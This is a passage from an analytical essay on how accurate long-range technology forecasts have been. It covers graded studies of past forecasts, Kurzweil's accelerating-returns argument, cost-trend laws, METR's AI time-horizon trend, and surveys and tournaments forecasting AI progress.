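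Both studies report that forecasts are as likely to put an event too late as too early. This comparison leaves out forecasts of events that did not happen, because the researchers could measure an error in the date only if the event had happened. In Mullins's data, that was true of 236 out of 423 forecasts. Suppose someone predicts ten events for the year 2000, and three happen in 1995, three in 2005 and four never. The measurable errors balance, even though seven of the ten events had not happened by 2000.

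### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti's own study produced a much higher score. They collected 81 forecasts of ground-warfare technology, nearly all for 2020, from five sources published in the 1990s. The sources ranged from a scholarly book to an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then graded the forecasts, with at least four grading each one.

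A forecast counted as entirely true if the technology had reached technology readiness level (TRL) 8 by 2020 in any technologically developed country. At that level, builders have completed the actual system and shown in tests that it works. Kott and Perconti didn't require TRL 9, which means the system has been proven in real missions, because an army can prove a weapon that way only if there is a conflict to use it in. They also accepted anything that was on sale or in experimental use. Graders could give partial credit, but 71 of the 81 statements scored either 0 or 1. The mean score was 0.76.

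Some of the forecasts were very easy to get right. One was that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. Another, from 1991, was that they would use drones as scouts, which several armies were already doing. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. If a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available if research went well, they graded the statement that it would be available. This gives a cautious forecaster too much credit if the technology arrives and too much blame if it doesn't.

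They give a still higher figure, 89%, for forecasts that pointed to a line of research that has advanced and is still being pursued. This measure may suit a manager deciding what to fund. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) similarly argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. But the 89% doesn't measure whether anyone's decisions improved. A forecast could also count as a success even if the technology always remained twenty years away, as long as the research made some progress and someone kept funding it.

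### One forecast under two rules

The 14% and 76% figures can both be correct because the two studies accept different dates. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a driverless vehicle would scout ahead of ground troops by 2020. Fye and colleagues would allow an error of 30% of the 24-year horizon, or about seven years, so they would accept any date from 2013 to 2027. Kott and Perconti would accept any date up to 2020.

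| What happens | Fye and colleagues | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|
| One country completes and tests such a vehicle in 2008. | Failure: 12 years early | 1 |
| One country does so in 2016. | Success | 1 |
| Nobody does so until 2025. | Success: 5 years late | 0 |
| Scout vehicles exist by 2016, but soldiers always have to steer them by remote control. | Failure | Partial credit, perhaps 0.5 |

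A list of forecasts could therefore score very badly under one rule and very well under the other, without any grader making a mistake, if most of the systems had appeared somewhere in the world long before their predicted dates. But the two studies graded different forecasts, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the rules. Kott and Perconti print all 81 statements, so someone could find out by looking up when each system first appeared and applying the 30% rule.

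Which rule is better depends on how the forecast will be used. Someone hoping for a treatment needs to know whether it will exist in time to help them, and an early arrival is good news. If an army plans for a rival's new weapon in 2020 and meets it in 2008, the forecast was bad, yet Kott and Perconti's rule would count it as fully correct. Neither study shows whether a technology became common, because even Fye and colleagues would count an accurate forecast of a first demonstration as a success.

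### Why Muehlhauser learned so little

Muehlhauser hoped to find out how far a grant-maker should trust long-range forecasts. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, he concludes that one can learn little of value from the existing studies, including the one he commissioned.

Vague wording is one reason forecasts are hard to grade, as with the 1964 forecast of a data store "with wide access". Mullins's team used a fixed dictionary in which "several" means four to ten, "soon" means one to five years and "significant" means more than 15%. This makes grading consistent, but the forecaster may have meant something else.

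Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. *The Year 2000* gave a figure for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The graders found two sources, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Few long-range forecasts state probabilities, so an author's confidence usually shows only in the wording, and the graders discarded most of that information. Mullins's team treated "will", "likely" and "probably" alike, and excluded forecasts that used "may" or "could". A forecast therefore received the same grade whether its author was certain of the event or thought it 65% likely.

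Muehlhauser's most serious complaint is that the studies have no good baseline. A score of 76% could be impressive or poor, depending on how many of the forecasts an ordinary educated person would have got right at the time. Researchers could have learned this from a poll taken alongside the original forecasts, or sometimes from a simple trend line. Muehlhauser doesn't find Mullins's estimate of how well blind guesses would score convincing, because it treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen, and many were not. One, for example, said that fusion power would not be a significant energy source in 2000.

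The same assumption led to some odd grades. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins's team marked it wrong because the stations already had them in 1972. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. The team marked it wrong because the share had reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early for the 30% rule.

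Kott and Perconti cite a small study that comes closer to having a baseline. In 1981, researchers listed 18 possible developments in mental health care, half of which the forecasters expected to happen and half of which they did not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone guessing at random would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty. The forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 predictions in one field are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

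Muehlhauser adds that most of the old forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies later checked the forecasts. Forecasters who expected to be checked might do better, so past scores could underestimate how accurate careful forecasters can be.

None of these studies counts important technologies that the forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti admit this about their own work and call such an omission as serious as a false prediction, since an enemy might build the weapon that an army failed to foresee. If a forecaster names ten technologies and all ten arrive, along with forty others of equal importance, the forecaster scores 100% despite predicting only a fifth of what happened. A low score therefore shouldn't reassure people who expect the future to resemble the present, because forecasters who wrongly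 predicted hibernation may also have missed something equally strange that did happen.

### Why forecasts about information do better

Kott and Perconti found a gap similar to Albright's. Their 38 forecasts about sensing, computing, communication and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while their 43 forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. If scores above 0.5 count as right, 84% of the information forecasts and 63% of the physical ones were right. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in thirty. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

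Albright's explanation is that by 1967 people could already see computing capability rising steadily and its cost falling steadily. Cheaper equipment let more people experiment, and their improvements kept these trends going. Kahn and Wiener only had to ask what businesses and households would do with much cheaper computing, but they had no similar trend to work from when forecasting hibernation.

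The economist John Kay argues in *the future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who in 1966 had projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. The Hudson Institute made that mistake. The projection would have been too low only in electronics. If Kay is right, forecasters may have been right about computers because they expected rapid progress in every field, not because they had special insight into this one.

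If Albright is right, computing forecasts should have come true roughly on schedule, whereas Kay's account implies that many came true early. The studies by Albright and by Kott and Perconti can't show which is right, because they count early arrivals as successes. Fye and colleagues counted them as failures and still found computer forecasts more accurate. That slightly favours Albright's explanation, but the pattern might have come from some other feature of the forecasts in their sample.

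The physical forecasts may also have been harder. Kott and Perconti's information forecasts include the availability of multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light, while their physical forecasts include a crewed combat vehicle that an aircraft frame would lift and carry for more than 1,500 kilometres. Some of the physical forecasts contradicted each other. One author said that no ground or air platform would carry laser weapons or electromagnetic guns, while others put both on aircraft, so at least two of these four statements had to be wrong. Leaving out all four would raise the physical average only to between 0.67 and 0.72, so contradictions explain little of the gap. Differences in difficulty might explain much more, but nobody can tell without a baseline.

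Demand also matters. Kay observed in 1998 that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but people didn't want them. Adding a function to a computer someone already owns costs little, but an undersea colony needs many people who would rather live there than on land.

Molecular manufacturing and the reversal of ageing are physical technologies, so the lower scores for that group are the better starting point for judging them. Even those scores may be too high a guide, because most of the forecasts scored were about much smaller advances, such as lighter vehicles and better missiles.

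## How well past trends predict future technology

Most of Kurzweil's predicted dates come from extrapolating past trends. The method has a respectable record, since quantitative methods performed best in Fye and colleagues' comparison. But even a trend based on accurate data can lead to a wrong forecast, because growth may slow or may continue without producing what the forecaster expected.

### The law of accelerating returns

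In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) begins by arguing that technological progress speeds itself up. People use each generation of tools to build the next, so better tools lead to faster progress. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further.

Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. He calls such a method a paradigm and claims that a new one takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits, so that together they form one long exponential. He describes this in Edge's *One Half an Argument* as a cascade of S-curves.

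His main evidence is computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines used electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits, and speed per dollar kept rising through all four changes. The doubling time also shortened, from three years before 1950 to two years by the mid-1960s and about one year by 2001.

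Kurzweil also offers a small mathematical model. He assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power per dollar. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, and so exponentially. When he adds spending that also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, which he calls double exponential growth. The curve he fitted to his data implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and less than eight months in 2050.

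Kurzweil's model assumes that a unit of computing adds as much useful knowledge later on as it did at the start. If engineers find the easy improvements first, knowledge might instead grow at a rate proportional only to the square root of computing power. Knowledge and computing power would still increase each other, but knowledge would grow as the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the one before. Kurzweil's equations therefore can't show that returns accelerate, because they leave out the main reason returns might not, which is that improvements may get harder to find.

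Ray Kurzweil applies his law of accelerating returns far beyond computing. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will have roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. But there is no unit for measuring overall progress, as there is for computing per dollar.

### Does another technology always take over?

The physicist Theodore Modis argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that growth in nature always meets a limit, so Kurzweil's exponential must be the early part of a larger S-curve. Modis had earlier fitted an S-curve to milestones in cosmic and human history and placed its steepest part near the present. His general point is sound, and Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a limit, though he expects nobody to come near it this century. Modis's date for the slowdown is much less well supported, because it depends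 on which events are counted as milestones and because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models a technology whose performance is the product of several components, each following its own S-curve and levelling off in turn. Suppose there are four components, and each adds 10 percentage points to the yearly growth rate while it is improving. Growth starts at about 40% a year, drops to 30% when the first component levels off, then to 20% and 10%, and finally stops. To keep growth at 40%, engineers must find a new component each time an old one levels off, and to produce the rising growth rate Kurzweil describes, they must find them faster than that.

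Kurzweil argues that when one technology reaches its limits, another will replace it and continue the trend, as has happened at least four times in computing. But he chose computing after seeing that its progress had continued. In air travel, jets replaced propeller planes and were followed by the supersonic Concorde, which left service in 2003 without a successor. Airline passengers now fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

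Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that "laws" like Kurzweil's can stop holding, and that faster hardware would be of little use without software to match. They expected the software to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. By this they meant that the more deeply scientists study a natural system such as the brain, the more special cases they find, and the harder further progress becomes.

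In his published reply to Allen, Kurzweil compared technological progress to a gas, whose molecules move unpredictably although its pressure and temperature follow exact laws. On software, he cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complicated, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes.

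The software example is good evidence that software improves as well as hardware, although it covers only one problem. The comparison with a gas is much less convincing, because physicists can derive the gas laws from the behaviour of enormous numbers of molecules, whereas Kurzweil has a handful of paradigm shifts and no theory for predicting when the next will come. The genome argument is mistaken because the length of the genome doesn't show how hard it is to understand the brain it helps produce.

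Progress in AI since 2011 has fit Kurzweil's view better than that of Allen and Greaves, who thought that programmers would need a deep scientific understanding of human thought. Engineers instead trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text, and got fluent conversation and working code without first explaining how the brain produces either. The complexity brake may still apply to brain emulation, which does require people to understand a brain in detail.

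### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers have tested a more modest claim than Kurzweil's, which is that the cost of a particular technology falls in a regular way. There are two common versions. Moore's law originally concerned the number of transistors on a chip, but in its general form it says that cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = c·e^(−mt)

Here t is time, c is the starting cost and m sets the speed of the fall. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to experience:

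cost = a·x^(−b)

In this formula, x is cumulative production (the number of units all producers have made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast producers learn. If b is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by 20%.

When production grows exponentially, Wright's law and Moore's law make the same prediction. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. After ten years and five doublings, the cost has fallen by 67%. Moore's law, which depends only on time, would describe the same fall as about 11% a year. The predictions differ only if the growth rate of production changes. If the next doubling took ten years, Wright's law would predict a fall of 20% over that decade, while Moore's law would predict another 67%.

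Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on 62 technologies, many of them industrial chemicals. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the data up to a past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind because production of most of the technologies had grown exponentially. Errors grew with the forecast horizon, and the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 2.5% a year.

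In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Farmer and Lafond asked how wide a forecaster's margin of error should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as moving by a steady trend plus a random shock each year, and checked this model by hindcasting on 53 technologies up to twenty years ahead. In its simplest version, the typical squared error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the horizon in years, and m is now the number of years of data. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the trend in the first place, and it becomes the larger part once the horizon is longer than the data.

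For a technology with yearly shocks of about 15% and ten years of data, a forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.5 five years ahead and about 3 twenty years ahead. Real errors are somewhat larger because, as Farmer and Lafond found, a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. They applied the full model to solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year. They found that the price would probably keep falling, but that there was about a 5% chance panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

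These results support part of Kurzweil's case. Costs of many technologies do fall exponentially, and a forecaster can learn something useful about the next ten or twenty years by extending the trend. But the rate varies widely, from a few percent a year for many chemicals to tens of percent for transistors and computer memory. The tests also assumed a constant rate for each technology, so they provide no evidence for the ever-rising rates in the law of accelerating returns. And the data cover products that companies made and sold for years. Neither law can be used to forecast a molecular assembler, which has no price history or cumulative production.

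Few studies extend past technology trends and check the forecasts against data that was not used to fit the trend. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues searched for such studies for their paper *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), and 25 of the 5,498 search results met their conditions. They report that no forecasting method is generally accepted as better than the rest.

### What a small error in the growth rate does

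Modest differences in growth rate lead to large differences in outcome over long periods. Growth of 40% a year for twenty years multiplies a quantity by about 840, while growth of 60% a year multiplies it by about 12,100, which is 14 times more. A forecaster with a few years of noisy data could easily mistake one rate for the other.

The error in the date is smaller. At 40% a year, the quantity reaches 12,100 times its starting value after 28 years, so someone who expected 60% growth would predict that level eight years too early. Kurzweil relies on this when he says that even a large mistake about the brain's computing power would shift his dates by only a few years. He is right as long as growth stays fast, but at 10% a year the quantity would take 99 years to reach the same level.

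Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023. He put that capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card of late 2022, cost $1,599, or a little under $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 8 × 10^13 ordinary arithmetic operations per second, which is short of his figure by a factor of roughly 240. With the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that many AI programs use, the factor is about 30. Closing those gaps would take five to eight years if computing per dollar doubled every year, or ten to sixteen if it grew 40% a year.

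His forecast of 2010 for supercomputers was much closer. The first machine to pass 2 × 10^16 on the standard test did so in 2013. Governments helped by spending more on each new supercomputer, but a forecast for a fixed $1,000 excludes gains from higher spending.

### When smaller transistors stopped being faster

Luu mainly objects that Kurzweil looks at the shape of a curve and ignores what produces it. He says Kurzweil combined transistor sizes from the silicon era with one much older data point, which bent the fitted curve upwards. Chip companies were also racing to beat an industry roadmap in those years, so progress was briefly faster than usual, and engineers knew this couldn't last.

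They also knew that a more important trend was about to end. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why smaller transistors could be faster without overheating. The power a switching transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to switch it), times the square of its voltage, times how often it switches. If the transistor shrinks by 30% in each direction, its capacitance and voltage can both fall to 0.7 of their old values, while its switching rate rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1/0.7, or about half. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, each using half the power, so the chip runs 40% faster and gives off no more heat.

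This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005. Very small transistors leak current even when they are off, and lowering the voltage further makes the leakage worse. If the voltage stays the same, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1/0.7, so each transistor uses as much power as before. With twice as many in the same area, the heat doubles. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds at the old rate. The fastest desktop processors ran at about 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and only about 6 gigahertz twenty years later.

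Transistors kept shrinking after 2005, so a chart of transistor counts shows no break that year, but a forecast of the speed of ordinary programs based on that chart would have been badly wrong. Designers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, which helps only if a job divides into parts that can run at the same time. Neural networks divide very well, which is a large part of why computing for AI kept growing quickly. Kurzweil deserves some credit for expecting future computers to work in parallel, as the brain does. But Luu recalls that undergraduates were already learning about the end of Dennard scaling when Kurzweil was forecasting double exponential growth.

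### AI time horizons as a live test

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, which means that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four minutes, however long GPT-4 itself took.

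In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the analysis with more tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year at the original rate and tenfold at the latest one.

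Someone extending the March 2025 trend from its starting point of about an hour would have forecast a seven-hour horizon for November 2026. METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but the old trend was clearly too slow.

The main alternative forecast did worse. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon data and placed its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, in June 2025. An S-curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at that point. Horizons in mid-2025 were a little under two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of between three and four hours. By the measure they used, it fitted the existing data better than METR's exponential did. But that same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about twelve hours, with a margin of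 error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end of that range is above the curve's ceiling. Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than make a rigorous one.

People who knew the data well also had trouble forecasting. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, used the trend to forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this looked much too low to her, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is closer to her first forecast. But she had been forecasting performance on the older tasks, so that figure is not a direct test of either forecast.

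METR's estimate of the doubling time is more trustworthy than its estimate of any single horizon. METR often has no human completion times for long tasks. In its January set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for such uncertainties. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, whereas counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Both the horizons and the doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This possible bias remains untested.

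Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons in 2023 and 2024 may reflect this easy stretch. It can't explain the recent pace, because horizons have since grown from about 1 hour to 27 hours, well beyond that range.

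### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's longest horizons come from tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so progress on them may be faster than on other tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics.

METR has started to include work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that on Epoch AI's own work, none of six leading models met the standard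 Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete far exceeds what AI achieves in real work. He compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies, looking at the length of task on which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Extending the trend gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times the figure of about twelve minutes for OpenAI's internal agents.

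Several choices make this ratio so large. The 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement, since Naam converted scores on another index into time horizons. It also describes the best model available anywhere. When he uses the models OpenAI's staff actually had, the ratio falls from 133 to 33. Requiring 80% success also raises the ratio. Using the same data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. Compared with METR's 27 hours at 50% success, that is a gap of roughly tenfold.

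A tenfold gap is still large, but at METR's latest growth rate it would amount to a delay of only a year. It matters more whether performance on real work is growing at the same rate. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend implied, though four months at one company is a short record. If the slower growth continues, people who use METR's doubling time to forecast the automation of research will predict it too early, by a margin that widens every year.

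### When a trend supports a forecast

A trend is most useful for forecasting the quantity that someone measured. In Kurzweil's example of the early Internet, the number of connected computers grew from 20,000 to 80,000 in two years during the 1980s, doubling every year. Ten doublings turn 20,000 into about 20 million, and the network had reached that size a decade later. The horizon was short, the quantity was easy to count, and the forecast didn't depend on what people would do with their connections.

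Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough limit on how far ahead a trend can usefully be extended. METR's first trend covered six years, and METR used it to forecast five years ahead, when it expected AI to do software tasks that take people a month. At that distance, uncertainty about the trend itself matters almost as much as all future shocks combined. Kurzweil had a century of data on computing, so he could reasonably look further ahead. But he forecast that the growth rate itself would rise, and he had only a few past changes in that rate from which to estimate how fast it was rising.

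Many forecasts about the Singularity also use a measured trend in one quantity to predict a different one. Kurzweil writes that computing power is necessary for human-level intelligence but not sufficient. His forecast of how much computing power $1,000 would buy was wrong. Machines still learned to hold a conversation, one of the main forecasts he had based on that trend, because companies ran them in data centres that cost billions.

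Kurzweil correctly expected the cost of reading DNA to fall exponentially, and it has dropped by a factor of more than 100,000 since 2001. But predicting when new treatments would arrive required a different trend, the productivity of drug research, which was falling. Scannell and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950.

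## Surveys, tournaments and dated scenarios of artificial intelligence

For most of the history of artificial intelligence, forecasters had no measured trend like METR's to extend, so they based their dates on their general sense of the field. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s expected far too much too soon. Since 2022, most groups of forecasters have expected too little, too late from AI programs, though not from robots.

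### Simon, Minsky and Dreyfus

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted in a lecture that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, computers would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967. The chess forecast took forty years to come true. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but computers did not produce important theorems in any number until 2026.

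Simon went further in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985 and Minsky's in the 1990s, when computers still could not reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph.

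Simon and Minsky were right that chess and mathematical proof don't require a biological brain, but they wrongly extrapolated from programs that solved small, tidy problems. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this step in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for RAND. He later compared such claims of progress to a man climbing a tree and reporting that he is on his way to the moon. Dreyfus argued that people see what matters in a situation without following explicit rules, so programmers would never manage to capture this ability in rules.

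Dreyfus's remark that no program could play even amateur chess described the programs of 1965 and was not a forecast. People often mock him for it because a program from MIT beat him in 1967. He was right on the main point, since AI based on hand-written rules disappointed its backers for decades.

Dreyfus's more ambitious claim has held up poorly. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) argued that human-like understanding depends on having a body and a human way of life, but programs without bodies now translate, converse and prove theorems. They learned to do so from examples, so their success fits his criticism of written rules but not his conclusion about what computers can't do. He had found a real fault in one method and took it as evidence against methods nobody had yet tried at scale.

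### Always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

Critics had long joked that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This contradicts the joke, but forecasters may still favor dates they expect to live to see. The test would not detect that bias in a thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years, for example.

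Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old complaint that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 said AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. Dates fifty years apart were common in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody had shown any expertise in predicting when AI would arrive. They thought this unsurprising, because people develop good judgment on tasks that give quick feedback, which AI forecasters had never had.

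Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and took this as a bad sign for the rest. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. A forecast made in 1990 for 2015, for example, could not be among the 15. The habit of saying "twenty years" also doesn't make every such forecast wrong. It was far too early in 1965, but a forecaster who said it in 2010 was naming 2030, a date that many forecasters now take seriously.

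### How researchers' dates have moved

Such a database contains only people who chose to publish a date, a weakness that surveys avoid. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050.

The largest surveys are those of Katja Grace and her colleagues, who wrote to researchers with recent papers at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes their first survey, from 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023, a response rate of 15%. Grace and her colleagues asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more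 cheaply than human workers, and asked a separate group a similar question about every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates in the two columns are about seventy years apart in 2023 and further apart in 2022. They should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that can do every task a surgeon does can do the surgeon's job. Another change of wording had a large effect. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years ahead, while those asked to give a probability for fixed years gave answers that put it 34 years ahead. Respondents evidently had no settled date in mind, and partly formed one in response to the question.

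The forecast dates also shift strongly with the news. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved by one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that people who had answered in 2016 gave a later date in 2019, 2076 instead of 2062, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. After ChatGPT appeared, the forecast moved 13 years closer in a single year. If researchers had had good reasons for their previous forecast, that year's events would not have moved it so far.

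*Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for the essay of that name by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, reports an even larger shift, with expert medians falling 27 years in six years, from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033. The 2060 date comes from surveys of AI researchers, but 2033 matches the median on the public forecasting site Metaculus, whose users are different people answering a different question.

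The researchers' forecasts about a particular ability could be far off, as mathematics shows. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, and the combined forecasts gave 33 of them at least an even chance within ten years. The six exceptions included proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals and solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The Forecasting Research Institute published *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* in November 2025. Its 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, although that question requires AI to solve the problem alone and a journal to publish the proof.

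AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala had used it as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a computer-checked proof of half of another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the quantum theory of the strong nuclear force. An early success suggests that the experts gave too little weight to the two years after their forecast, though it doesn't contradict a 60% chance by 2040.

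Judging the surveys by mathematics alone would be unfair, because AI has exceeded expectations most in that field. Another of the six exceptions was installing the electrical wiring in a new house, and no robot is close to doing this.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results.

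Four questions concerned AI's scores on tests. The table shows what probability each group had given to the result that actually occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
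| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One surprise at 2.3% proves little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see about one in 43 events rated that unlikely happen. The superforecasters gave all four results a low probability, but better language models caused all four, so they amount to one large mistake about language models rather than four independent ones.

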